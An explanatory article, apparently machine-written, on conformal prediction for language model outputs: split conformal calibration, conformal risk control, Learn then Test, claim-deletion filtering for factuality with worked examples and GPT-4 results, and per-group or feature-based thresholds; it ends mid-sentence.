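# Conformal prediction for language model outputs: calibrated confidence, filtering after generation and stopping during generation

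## How conformal calibration turns a score into a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that attaches a stated error rate to a predictive model's output. It starts from a score, a number that measures how doubtful or trustworthy an output looks, and uses labelled examples to find a cut-off on that score. A user who follows the cut-off is then wrong no more often than a rate chosen in advance, such as one case in ten. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the method to work that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues began in the late 1990s. The method requires no assumptions about how the model works internally, which makes it attractive for language models, whose errors are hard to analyse directly. With language models, researchers have mostly used it to delete doubtful claims or reasoning steps from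 finished text. More recently, they have used it to decide during generation whether the model may stop.

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the calculation on the longer text. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning models as first writing a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps toward a solution, and then a final answer.

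One can get a confidence value from a language model by reading its token probabilities, asking it how sure it is, or sampling several answers and counting how many agree. These values don't necessarily match how often the model is right. A token probability, for example, measures how expected a piece of wording is, so a popular misconception may score high. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) calls a system poorly calibrated when its confidence level does not match its error probability, and lists this among the common failings of language systems. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, October 2026) still says that the raw uncertainty signals of modern language models are not inherently calibrated, although they help rank outputs from safer to riskier.

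A developer who accepts every answer with a confidence above 0.9 can't tell from that threshold what share of the accepted answers will be wrong. Wang and colleagues compared several confidence signals for ending a model's reasoning early and found that the threshold that produced a given error rate differed substantially between signals. They therefore let the user set the error rate, which has a plain meaning, and then derive the threshold from data, as all conformal methods do.

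### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, uses separate data to train the model and to set the threshold. (An older version, full conformal prediction, retrains the model for every candidate answer, which is infeasible for a large language model.) The split version has four steps.

1. Choose a score s(x, y) for a question x and a candidate answer y, with larger values meaning more doubt. For a multiple-choice question, one minus the probability that the model gives to option y will do.
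2. Collect a calibration set: n labelled examples, kept apart from training and testing. Compute the score of the right answer to each question.
3. Choose the target error rate α, the share of cases in which the user accepts a failure. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th as the threshold λ. The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new question, return every candidate answer whose score is at most λ.

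The result is a set of answers, which fails if it omits the right answer. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the right answer.

With n = 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, (n+1)(1−α) = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. Suppose that score is 0.72, which means the model gave the right option a probability below 0.28 on nine of the calibration questions. For a new question, the model gives the four options probabilities of 0.55, 0.31, 0.09 and 0.05. Their scores are 0.45, 0.69, 0.91 and 0.95, so the procedure returns the first two options, whose scores are below the threshold.

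Ranking the scores shows why such a set contains the right answer nine times out of ten. If the new question is of the same kind as the calibration questions, the score of its right answer is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions when sorted together with the 99 calibration scores. It is at most the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when it lands in one of the lowest 90 positions, which has probability 90/100. This proof does not depend on the model, the subject of the questions or the quality of the score.

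The formula includes the "+1" because the new score takes a place in the ranking too. With 100 calibration scores, the new score has 101 possible positions. Setting the threshold at the 90th smallest calibration score would cover 90 of those positions, or 89.1%, which falls short of the 90% target. The formula uses the 91st smallest instead, which gives coverage of 90.1%. When no two scores can tie, coverage lies between 1−α and 1−α + 1/(n+1), so it exceeds the target by little, if at all. Ties can only raise coverage.

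A very small calibration set cannot support a strict error target. With α = 0.1 and eight examples, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist, so the method must return every possible answer to keep its guarantee. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) states the condition as α ≥ 1/(n+1), so a 10% target needs at least nine examples and a 1% target needs at least 99.

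Conformal calibration makes the guarantee valid even when the score is bad, but the usefulness of the output depends on the score. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) illustrate this with an extreme case in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. If the scores are random noise, the procedure returns a random selection of the possible answers, large enough to contain the right one 90% of the time. This selection meets the target error rate but is useless. A good score gives the same error rate with small sets on easy questions and larger ones on hard questions.

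The rank argument does not require a list of options. Mohri and Hashimoto describe the method using nested sets, a formulation that also works for free text. Each set is indexed by a number t and contains all the sets with smaller t. The score of a right answer is the smallest t whose set contains it, which is the minimum safe setting for that question. Calibration picks a t that is safe for enough of the questions. For text, raising t can mean making an answer vaguer or shorter, until it is empty and so cannot be false. Because language models do not always produce nested outputs, Mohri and Hashimoto define the score as the smallest t such that it and every higher t are safe. The guarantee then holds without nesting, and only the upper bound on coverage still depends on it.

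### What exchangeability requires

In the rank argument, "of the same kind" means that the calibration examples and the new case, taken together, are exchangeable. A sequence of examples is exchangeable when every reordering of it has the same joint probability. Independent draws from one source satisfy this condition, and so do random draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though they are not independent.

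Campos and colleagues point out that exchangeability is incompatible with most language generation, since each token depends on the tokens before it. The usual remedy is to treat a whole question, with everything the model wrote in response, as a single example. Cheung and colleagues do this for reasoning traces. The steps within a trace may depend on each other in any way, and only the traces have to be exchangeable. They note that this condition holds if the calibration and future questions come independently from the same distribution of tasks, the same model answers them with the same prompting procedure, and the labels follow the same protocol.

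The conditions for this guarantee are easy to break. A threshold calibrated on school arithmetic carries no guarantee for olympiad problems, and the guarantee is also lost when the model is updated or different people start asking the questions. Some extensions weight the calibration examples by how closely they resemble the new case. In the version that Campos and colleagues describe, the promised coverage falls below 1−α by an amount that grows with a statistical distance developers seldom know, the distance between the data in their original order and the data with the new case swapped into an earlier position.

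An analyst can also lose the guarantee, less visibly, by looking at the calibration set too early. An exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues describes an analyst who has two trained models, checks which makes smaller errors on the calibration set, and then calibrates that model on the same examples. Coverage of 1−α is no longer guaranteed, because the analyst has picked a model that happens to suit the calibration examples, and the new case had no part in the choice. The new case's score is therefore no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. The score, and every design choice behind it, has to be final before calibration begins.

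### On average over what?

Split conformal prediction gives a marginal guarantee, one that holds on average over questions and over calibration sets.

The coverage guarantee averages over questions, so it can hold even when a procedure always fails for one group. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. A procedure whose sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B still achieves the promised 90% coverage. People in group B would want at least 90% coverage for each individual input, but no method can guarantee this in general without further assumptions. Guarantees within chosen groups of questions are possible, but they require more data.

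The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, but a developer calibrates once and keeps the resulting threshold. If the target is 90%, that threshold's true coverage might be 87% or 93%. With n independent calibration examples and no tied scores, coverage across calibration sets follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1−α)(n+1) and α(n+1), provided these are whole numbers. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, the mean is 90% and the standard deviation is about three percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest 1,000 examples as a rough guide to a sufficient size, and report that coverage then typically falls between 88% and 92%. The spread shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Labels for long model outputs are expensive, so calibration sets can easily be much smaller than 1,000.

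### Conformal risk control: bounding an expected loss

A set that either contains the right answer or does not is a narrow notion of success. A user may care about the fraction of relevant items that a system missed, or about some other cost between zero and one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to such cases. For every example i and threshold λ there is a loss Lᵢ(λ), never larger than some maximum B. In their convention a larger λ means a more cautious output, and the loss must be monotone: more caution never makes it worse. The most cautious setting must always meet the target. Let R̂(λ) be the average loss on the n calibration examples. The procedure takes the smallest λ for which

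n/(n+1) × R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α,

and the expected loss on a new case is then at most α.

The second term on the left stands in for the new case, whose loss is unknown. If we knew that loss, we could average all n+1 losses and find the least cautious threshold, λ′, at which the average is at most α. Since λ′ depends on the n+1 examples as a group and not on their order, the new case is equally likely to be any one of them, so its expected loss at λ′ equals the average, which is at most α. Because we don't know the new loss, we substitute B, the largest value it could have. The resulting threshold is at least as cautious as λ′. The loss is monotone, so a more cautious threshold cannot increase it, and the expected loss on the new case is still at most α.

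When the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the rule requires that (failures + 1)/(n + 1) not exceed α. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, this allows at most nine failures, so the threshold is again the 90th smallest score. Split conformal prediction is the special case of conformal risk control that uses this loss.

In one test of the procedure, Angelopoulos and colleagues used a system that lists the objects in photographs containing several objects each. The loss was the fraction of the objects present that the system missed, and the target was 0.1. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 4,000 calibration images, the average loss was 0.0996, with a standard deviation of 0.0052. In another test, which involved marking polyps in medical images and used 1,000 calibration images, the average loss was 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. The averages are just under the target,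 as the theory predicts, and individual splits fall on both sides of it.

The monotonicity requirement excludes some losses, such as the share of an answer's claims that are false, because they can rise as the filter gets stricter. If one of four claims is false, the share is 25%, but if a stricter filter deletes a true claim, it rises to 33%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses of this sort, the procedure's expected loss can be arbitrarily close to the maximum, B. They also give a repair, which replaces the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. This restores the bound, but if the loss is far from monotone, the resulting threshold will be too cautious to be of much use. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) addresses the non-monotone case directly, and *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization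 of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction for improving valid procedures under the same exchangeability assumption.

### Learn then Test: certifying thresholds one by one

Another method, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), does not require monotonicity and gives a stronger guarantee about the threshold a developer ends up using. It treats the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The developer lists candidate thresholds λ₁, …, λ_N. For each one, the null hypothesis is that the risk at that threshold, meaning the expected loss on future cases, exceeds α. The calibration data yield a p-value for each hypothesis, which bounds the probability of seeing results at least this good if that hypothesis were true. When the p-value is small enough, the developer rejects the null hypothesis and certifies the threshold.

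When failure is yes-or-no and k of n calibration examples fail, the p-value is the binomial probability of at most k failures in n independent cases that each fail with probability α. Any higher failure rate would make so few failures even less likely, so ruling out α also rules out every higher rate.

Each test has some chance of certifying a bad threshold, so testing more thresholds raises the chance of certifying at least one that is bad. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the permitted error δ by the number of candidates. This can be too strict when data are scarce. With 50 calibration examples and α = 0.1, even a threshold that produces no errors has a p-value of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.0052. If δ is 0.05 and there are ten candidates, each needs a p-value of at most 0.005, so none can be certified.

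Fixed-sequence testing avoids this. The developer orders the candidates before looking at the calibration data, usually from most to least cautious, and tests each at the full level δ. Testing stops at the first candidate that does not pass. Suppose the candidates in order produce 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 1 failures out of 50. The first four pass. The fifth has a p-value of 0.112 and does not pass, so the sixth is not certified, even though the third and fourth passed with the same number of failures. The procedure needs no correction for the number of candidates because the developer can certify a bad threshold only if the earliest bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

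With probability at least 1−δ, every threshold in the certified collection then meets the risk limit. A developer may pick any of them, for example the one that keeps the most text or uses the least computation, and may use the same calibration data to choose. If no threshold passes, the developer has no certified threshold to use. The framework assumes independent draws from one distribution, which is slightly stronger than the exchangeability that conformal risk control needs. The developer also has to fix the size of the calibration set beforehand, because checking after every new example and stopping once the p-value looks good would invalidate these tests. Other tests stay valid under continuous checking.

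### Fifty examples, two thresholds

Bounding an average and certifying a threshold give very different results when the calibration set is small. With n = 50, α = 0.1 and yes-or-no failures, conformal risk control requires (failures + 1)/51 to be at most 0.1, which allows up to four failures. Certification also needs an error level δ, the allowed chance over the draw of the calibration set that a certified threshold misses its target. At δ = 0.05, a binomial test of one threshold chosen in advance requires a p-value of at most 0.05, which allows at most one failure.

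| Failures among 50 | (failures + 1)/51 | Binomial p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 0.059 | 0.112 |
| 3 | 0.078 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.098 | 0.431 |
| 5 | 0.118 | 0.616 |

Conformal risk control allows four failures. The binomial test allows one, so the developer needs an observed failure rate of 2% or less to certify with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 10%.

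The exact binomial test is more lenient than the alternatives. For general use, Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend a p-value that combines the Hoeffding and Bentkus inequalities and works for any loss between zero and one. In this example, one failure gives a p-value of 0.077 by that formula, so a threshold would pass only with no failures. The Hoeffding inequality alone, which Angelopoulos and Bates use for teaching, gives 0.37 even with no failures. Two implementations of the same framework can therefore certify very different thresholds from the same data.

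Conformal risk control guarantees that if many people each drew a fresh calibration set, set their threshold by the rule and answered one new question, at most 10% of them would see a failure. This guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so the failure rate for any one set can be higher. If no scores are tied, the true failure rate follows a Beta distribution, which puts it above 10% for about 43% of calibration sets of this size and above 15% for about 11%. Other sets give rates well below 10%, which keeps the average within the target.

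For 95% of calibration sets, the certified threshold fails on at most 10% of future questions in the long run. For the other 5%, nothing limits how far the true failure rate exceeds that target. This guarantee suits a company that calibrates once and then answers a million questions, because conformal risk control only bounds the average failure rate over many possible calibration sets, and the company uses just one. Someone who recalibrates constantly, across many tasks, may be satisfied with the average guarantee, which allows a looser threshold. Neither method guarantees anything about a particular question.

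The failure rates that the two rules allow get closer as the number of examples grows. With 1,000 examples, conformal risk control allows 99 failures and the binomial test allows about 84. Much of the apparent strictness of certification in small experiments therefore comes from having few labels.

### Calibrated decisions and calibrated probabilities

Calibration also has an older meaning, which is easy to confuse with conformal calibration. A forecaster's probabilities are calibrated if events given a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A language model calibrated in this sense would be right on 80% of the answers to which it assigned a confidence of 0.8.

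Conformal calibration adjusts the threshold for accepting an answer and leaves the model's scores unchanged. A model that gives a score of 0.95 to answers that are right 70% of the time will still do so after calibration. The guarantee covers how often the rule "return what passes the threshold" fails over all cases. A user therefore cannot conclude that a particular accepted answer with a score of 0.95 is 95% likely to be right, or even 90% likely.

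Calibration and good ranking do not imply each other. A model that reported 70% confidence in every answer and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its score would be useless for telling good answers from bad. A score with no probabilistic meaning can still support an excellent decision rule if it ranks outputs well.

The error rate also covers every case, including those where the rule returns nothing. Cheung and colleagues' procedure keeps the opening steps of a reasoning trace and discards the rest, and it counts an empty result as a success because it contains no error. Suppose a filter with a 10% target returns an empty answer to half of all questions and fails on 10% of all questions. All the failures are among the non-empty answers, so the error rate among those answers is 20%.

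## Removing uncertain claims from a finished answer

Split conformal prediction returns every candidate answer that passes the threshold, so it needs a list of candidates first. That list is short for a multiple-choice question with four options, but for a biography or a proof it includes every possible text. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conformal Language Modeling* that nobody can go through all of these, whatever calibration method comes afterwards. They instead sample whole answers until the collection probably contains a good one.

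Mohri and Hashimoto add that the resulting sets would be too large to use. Someone who asks where Abraham Lincoln was born gains little from ten thousand sentences, one of which is probably right. Some earlier methods handled only multiple-choice questions. Others gave guarantees for single tokens, but those guarantees do not combine into one for a whole text.

### An answer as a set of statements

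Mohri and Hashimoto's method, conformal factuality, gives the user one text instead of a set. It relies on entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky" entails "Lincoln was born in Kentucky", which in turn entails "Lincoln was born in the United States". Every answer y therefore has an entailment set, the set of all statements that entail it:

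E(y) = {y′ : y′ entails y}

The entailment set of "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" contains a more specific statement for every town and farm in the state. Let y* be the reference, a text that contains the truth about the question. The answer y is correct exactly when y* entails it, which means that y* belongs to E(y). A coverage guarantee for E(y) therefore guarantees that y is correct, without our having to list the set's members.

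A vaguer answer has a larger entailment set, so it is more likely to cover the truth. Mohri and Hashimoto use this in their back-off algorithm, which starts with the model's original answer and moves through versions that assert less and less, the last of which asserts nothing. Calibration determines where it stops. The theory allows any way of making an answer less specific. Their implementation deletes claims, which are single statements that a reader can judge true or false.

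The reference can be very broad, such as the Wikipedia pages on a topic or everything a Google search can find. Domain experts, crowd workers or an automatic fact checker may decide whether it entails a claim. The guarantee holds for any of these choices, but "correct" then means correct according to whoever or whatever labelled the calibration set.

### The algorithm

Calibration takes five steps. The scores here measure trust, so a higher score means a claim looks more likely to be true.

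1. Collect n questions, have the model answer them, and split each answer into claims.
2. Score every claim.
3. Label every claim true or false against the reference.
4. Find each answer's safe threshold, the lowest cut-off from which everything kept is true, both at that cut-off and at every stricter one. This is the highest score that any false claim in the answer received. An answer without false claims gets the lowest possible value.
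5. Choose the target error rate α and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of the n safe thresholds as the threshold λ.

For a new question, the model writes its answer in full. The software then splits the answer into claims, scores them, deletes those scoring below λ and merges the rest into prose, all without needing labels.

The shortcut in step 4 assumes that the merged text is true exactly when all the claims in it are true, so a labeller has to judge each claim only once. If merging can change the content, Mohri and Hashimoto give a second, more laborious procedure in which the labeller judges the merged text at one cut-off after another. In their experiments, GPT-4 merges the claims with instructions to add nothing. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, object that letting a language model repair the filtered text brings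 back the risk of made-up claims. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the surviving claims next to the merged text, which at least lets a reader check it.

Mohri and Hashimoto's formula keeps claims that score at least the cut-off λ, so it would keep a false claim that scores exactly λ. They avoid such ties by adding a little random noise to the scores. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps only claims that score strictly above λ, and the example below follows that rule.

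### The theorem, and why an empty answer counts as correct

Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem gives the same two bounds as ordinary split conformal prediction:

1 − α ≤ P(the reference entails the filtered answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1)

The lower bound requires exchangeable examples, an α of at least 1/(n+1), and a final back-off stage whose output contains no claims. The proof applies the earlier rank argument with safe thresholds as the scores. This works because filtering at λ leaves only true claims whenever the new answer's safe threshold is at most λ.

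The upper bound requires two more conditions. Each deletion must enlarge the entailment set, which follows from the assumption about merging, and no two answers may share a safe threshold. The second condition fails when many answers contain no false claims, because they all share the lowest threshold. If 75% of a model's answers are entirely true before filtering, a user who sets a target of 50% will get answers that are entirely true at least 75% of the time. The upper bound is therefore informative only for targets above the model's unfiltered accuracy.

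The theorem also depends on counting an empty answer as correct. In some answers, every claim is false or a false claim has the highest score, so a threshold that removes all the false claims removes everything. If an empty answer counted as a failure, these answers would fail at every threshold. For example, if every claim were false in 30% of a model's answers, no deletion rule could bring the failure rate below 30%, so a 10% target would be impossible. Counting an empty answer as correct is logically sound because it contains no false claims, and it makes every permitted target reachable for any model, however poor. But the guarantee then sets no minimum on how much text remains. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that the threshold may be high enough to leave answers uninformative or empty, and Chen and colleagues found that this was a problem in practice with newer models at strict targets.

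### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants short biographies in which at most 20% of the filtered answers contain a false claim, and has labelled the claims in nine biographies as true or false. One of the nine has five claims, with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30. The claims scored 0.70 and 0.30 are false. The safe threshold for this biography is 0.70, the higher of the two false claims' scores. Removing every claim that scored 0.70 or lower deletes both false claims, but also the true claim that scored 0.60.

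The developer repeats this for the other eight biographies and sorts the nine safe thresholds:

0, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.92

The first biography had no false claims. With n = 9 and α = 0.2, (n+1)(1−α) = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so λ is the eighth value, 0.80. At this threshold, only the biography with a safe threshold of 0.92 still contains an error.

A user now asks about an invented botanist, Marta Ellingsen. The model's answer splits into five claims. The last column shows whether each claim is true, which the developer would not know in practice.

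| Claim | Score | Result at λ = 0.80 | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellingsen was a Norwegian botanist | 0.97 | kept | true |
| Ellingsen studied alpine mosses | 0.91 | kept | true |
| Ellingsen taught in Bergen | 0.84 | kept | true |
| Ellingsen's birth year was 1871 | 0.66 | deleted | true |
| Ellingsen discovered forty species | 0.35 | deleted | false |

The merged answer reads: "Marta Ellingsen was a Norwegian botanist who studied alpine mosses and taught in Bergen." It contains no errors, but the filter removed a correct birth year. A threshold of 0.35 would have been strict enough for this answer. The developer can't know that without labels, so they apply the threshold that was strict enough for eight of the nine calibration biographies. If the claim about Bergen had been false, the filter would still have kept it, and this answer would have been one of the failures that the target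 allows.

The choice of α strongly affects how many claims remain. At α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.45 and four claims survive. At α = 0.1, it rises to 0.92 and only the first survives. At α = 0.05, nine labelled biographies are too few, so the filter must delete every claim.

### The 2024 experiments with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers in the winter of 2023–24. They also used GPT-4 to split the answers into claims, score the claims and merge the ones that were kept. They took the first 50 questions from each of three datasets: FActScore, which asks for biographies of people; NaturalQuestions, which contains real Google search queries; and MATH, a set of mathematics problems, where they treated each step of a solution as a claim.

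They labelled the claims themselves, checking facts with Google, because they had found extensive errors in labels by crowd workers in earlier research. They labelled each claim factual, subjective, unverifiable or false, and counted only factual and subjective claims as correct. An answer could therefore fail because it included a claim the labellers could not confirm, even if no claim was proven false.

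An answer counted as correct only if all its claims did. The table gives the paper's main correctness figures and the approximate share of claims that the best scoring method removed.

| Dataset | Correct before filtering | Correct after filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 30% | 80% | about half |
| NaturalQuestions | 78% | 93% | about a quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 95% | about a tenth, for a gain of some 15 points |

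In the paper's detailed results, the starting point on FActScore is closer to 25%, and removing one tenth of the claims on MATH corresponds to a gain of about 15 percentage points. The full rise to 95% therefore presumably required removing more claims. Biographies start so low because each contains many claims, and one wrong claim makes the whole answer count as wrong.

To test the guarantee, Mohri and Hashimoto randomly split the 50 answers in each dataset into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, and repeated this 1,000 times. Average correctness followed the target closely, but correctness in single splits varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. The rank argument predicts a similar spread for splits of this size without ties, about seven points at a 90% target and 11 at an 80% target. Some of the variation comes from the small test sets, so a larger calibration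 set alone would not remove all of it.

Calibrating on 25 examples also limits how strict the target can be. At α = 0.05, the formula selects the highest of the 25 safe thresholds, so a single unusual answer determines how much text the filter removes from every future answer. To measure the share of claims removed, Mohri and Hashimoto used more of the data, filtering each answer with a threshold calibrated on the other 49.

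On FActScore with α = 0.2, the filter removed around half the claims from most biographies, so it was not simply rejecting hard questions and passing easy ones untouched. The amount removed varied widely. A paragraph on the baseball pitcher Jesse Foppert lost little more than a remark about being a top prospect in 2003, while one on the architect Zelma Wilson shrank to the statement that Wilson was an American architect. The filter removed all of a biography of the athlete Luis Guillermo Rivera, and the merging model instead wrote that it was uncertain and recommended a search engine.

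The share of claims kept may overstate how much information survived, since splitting an answer into claims can produce trivial ones. One filtered answer from NaturalQuestions includes the claim that the basketball player Donovan Mitchell "is a person" before giving his position in the draft. Such claims easily get high scores and count as much as any other.

These figures describe GPT-4 as it was then, and the thresholds do not carry over to other models. Chen and colleagues calibrated filters on Mohri and Hashimoto's GPT-4 data and applied them to answers from a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The Qwen3-4B answers were not exchangeable with the GPT-4 answers, so the theorem no longer applied. Correctness could fall below the target, especially at strict settings, and the drop was large on MATH. Some scoring methods still met the target with Qwen3-4B, but they deleted many more true claims and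 did not meet it consistently with other models.

### Scoring the claims

The guarantee holds for any scoring method, but a poor one deletes many true claims before it reaches the false ones. Mohri and Hashimoto compared five:

- **Random scoring** gives each claim a random number and serves as a baseline.
- **Ordinal scoring** trusts claims more the earlier they appear in the answer. This is the second baseline.
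- **Confidence scoring** asks GPT-4 to rate each claim from 0 to 1 while it splits the answer. The prompt gives "the earth is round" as an example of a 1 and the birthday of an obscure person as an example of a 0.
- **Frequency scoring** has GPT-4 answer the same question five more times, with a setting that makes the answers vary. GPT-4 then marks whether each new answer supports a claim (1), contradicts it (−1) or does not bear on it (0). Confidence scores break ties.
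- **Oracle scoring** uses the true labels. No real system could do this, but it shows how well a perfect scorer would perform.

Both methods based on GPT-4's own judgement gave a reasonable trade-off between correctness and text kept. Frequency scoring, which produced the shares of claims removed in the table above, looked the most promising. It takes more computation because each question needs five extra answers and a comparison with each. It is less reliable when the model makes the same mistake every time, because the repetition raises the false claim's score.

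Mohri and Hashimoto also tried replacing each claim's score with its rank within the answer, divided by the number of claims. The filter then removes a similar share of every answer. The share removed varied less between answers but was slightly larger on average, probably because the filter removes about as much from an answer with no errors as from one with many.

Another variant counts an answer as successful if at least a chosen fraction of its surviving claims are true. Mohri and Hashimoto set this fraction at 70% for FActScore, 90% for NaturalQuestions and 80% for MATH. The same kind of lower bound holds, and the filter removed fewer claims, but they judged the gains small. This version also loses the simplest property of the original guarantee, that a successful answer contains no false claims.

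Starting with fewer false claims can save text, as better scoring does. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) notes that quality also depends on how many false claims the original answer contains, which a stronger model or better source material can reduce.

### What deletion cannot do

The filter only deletes claims, so it can't add a fact the model left out or correct one the model got wrong. An answer about a medicine can omit the most dangerous side effect and still count as correct if everything it mentions is true.

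In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples from MATH, the problem is to compute i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 correctly simplified the first and last terms to i, but it also gave i for the middle term, which is −i, so its total was 3i instead of i. The filter deleted the false step and the false total. The remaining partial solution, i + i⁻²⁵ + i, is better than a wrong answer, but the user still has to work out the middle term and the sum.

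In a second, more troubling example, the problem asks for the sum of all integers that satisfy |x| + 1 > 7 and |x + 1| ≤ 7. GPT-4 simplified both conditions correctly, then named −7 and 7 as the solutions and gave their sum as 0. The correct solutions are −8 and −7, whose sum is −15. The filtered version keeps the correct simplifications and ends with the statement that the sum of −7 and 7 is 0. That statement is true, but a reader would take it for the answer to the problem. The method judges each claim separately, and *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by accounting for how steps depend on each other.

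Emmenegger and colleagues measured the loss on a larger scale. They reimplemented the filter for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model of intermediate ability on these tasks, and ran it on 682 biographies and the 500 problems of the standard MATH test set. Their version split answers by sentence instead of using a model to extract claims. The guarantee held, but at correctness targets of 60% and above, the filtered MATH solutions were very often too incomplete to lead to the right final answer. Deletion did less harm to the biographies, where most facts do not depend on one another. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, rated the filtered biographies higher on average than the output of Emmenegger and colleagues' own method, which keeps answers whole but refuses more often. Whether human readers would also prefer a heavily cut biography to a refusal is an open question.

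Deletion is least useful when the whole answer is one doubtful fact, such as a date, because the filter can only return the fact or nothing. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) makes such a claim vaguer instead. The method samples many answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and starts from the most frequent group. It then adds the other groups step by step, nearest in meaning first, and has a language model write a claim that covers everything included so far. If the samples date Brexit to 2020, 2019 and 2016, with 2020 the most common, the method adds 2019 before 2016, since a claim about neighbouring years is easier to state.

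This method backs off by rewording claims, which is closer to the Lincoln example than deleting them. Prompting cannot guarantee that each new claim is more general than the last, so Jiang and colleagues calibrate the degree of vagueness with Learn then Test, which does not require the risk to fall steadily as claims get vaguer. A vaguer claim can be true where the original was false and still tell the user something, though it does not give the exact date.

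## Adjusting the filter to the question

The deletion filter applies one threshold to every answer, whatever the subject. Its guarantee holds on average over questions, so it can leave more errors in answers on hard subjects while deleting more than it needs to from answers on easy ones.

Suppose half of a developer's questions concern famous people and half concern obscure ones. A filtered answer fails if it still contains a false claim, and the target error rate α is 10%.

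| Threshold λ | Failures, famous people | Failures, obscure people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10% | 34% | 22% |
| 0.80 | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| 0.90 | 1% | 10% | 5.5% |

Calibrating on the mixed questions gives a threshold of 0.80, and the average failure rate matches the 10% target. But answers about obscure figures fail almost twice as often as the target allows. For famous figures, the filter removes every true claim that scored between 0.60 and 0.80, and the failure rate is lower than it needs to be. Separate thresholds of 0.60 for famous figures and 0.90 for obscure ones would give both groups a 10% failure rate.

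*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps of this kind across eight categories of question. At α = 0.2, a single threshold left 85.6% of Mistral 7B's answers about inventions free of false claims, but only 73.3% of its answers about landmarks. For Gemma-3 12B, the figures ranged from 87.7% for films to 65.1% for artworks. A gap remained at the stricter target of α = 0.05, where Mistral's failure rate was about 9% on landmarks and 2% on inventions.

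### A separate threshold for each group

The simplest remedy is to sort the calibration questions into groups and calibrate each group separately. Exchangeable examples remain exchangeable within a group, so the rank argument applies there too. On average over calibration sets, at least 1−α of each group's filtered answers will contain no false claims.

Each group then needs its own labels. Twenty groups with 50 examples each require 1,000 labelled answers, and at α = 0.1 the true correctness rate within a group would still vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about four percentage points. The developer must also define the groups before calibration and be able to tell which group a new question belongs to. If the groups overlap, as "medical" and "rarely discussed" do, every combination needs its own calibration set, so the developer soon runs out of labelled answers.

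### Fitting the threshold to the prompt

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) replace the separate thresholds with a function g(X), where X is a list of features of the prompt and response, such as the topic, the length or the number of views of a related Wikipedia page. They fit g by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile from the features, much as ordinary regression estimates an average.

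The regression predicts each answer's safe threshold S, the lowest cut-off that leaves only true claims. It minimises the pinball loss, which depends on the difference r = S − g(X):

ℓ(r) = (1−α) × r if r ≥ 0, and α × |r| if r < 0.

With α = 0.1, the loss for a threshold that is too low is nine times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount. If g must be a single number, raising it slightly reduces the loss at rate 1−α for each example whose safe threshold is above g and increases it at rate α for each example whose safe threshold is below. The total loss is therefore smallest when a share α of the safe thresholds is above g, which makes the best g the usual 1−α quantile. When g can use features, it can give famous and obscure people different thresholds, and overlapping groups can share data.

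An ordinary fit would leave out the new question, so the rank argument would no longer hold. Cherian and colleagues therefore add the new question to the data with a guessed safe threshold, refit the regression and check whether the guess is no higher than the fitted value. The largest guess that passes becomes the cut-off. This can be slightly too cautious, so they also give a randomised version that meets the target exactly.

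The guarantee covers every function f in the family F from which the regression could choose:

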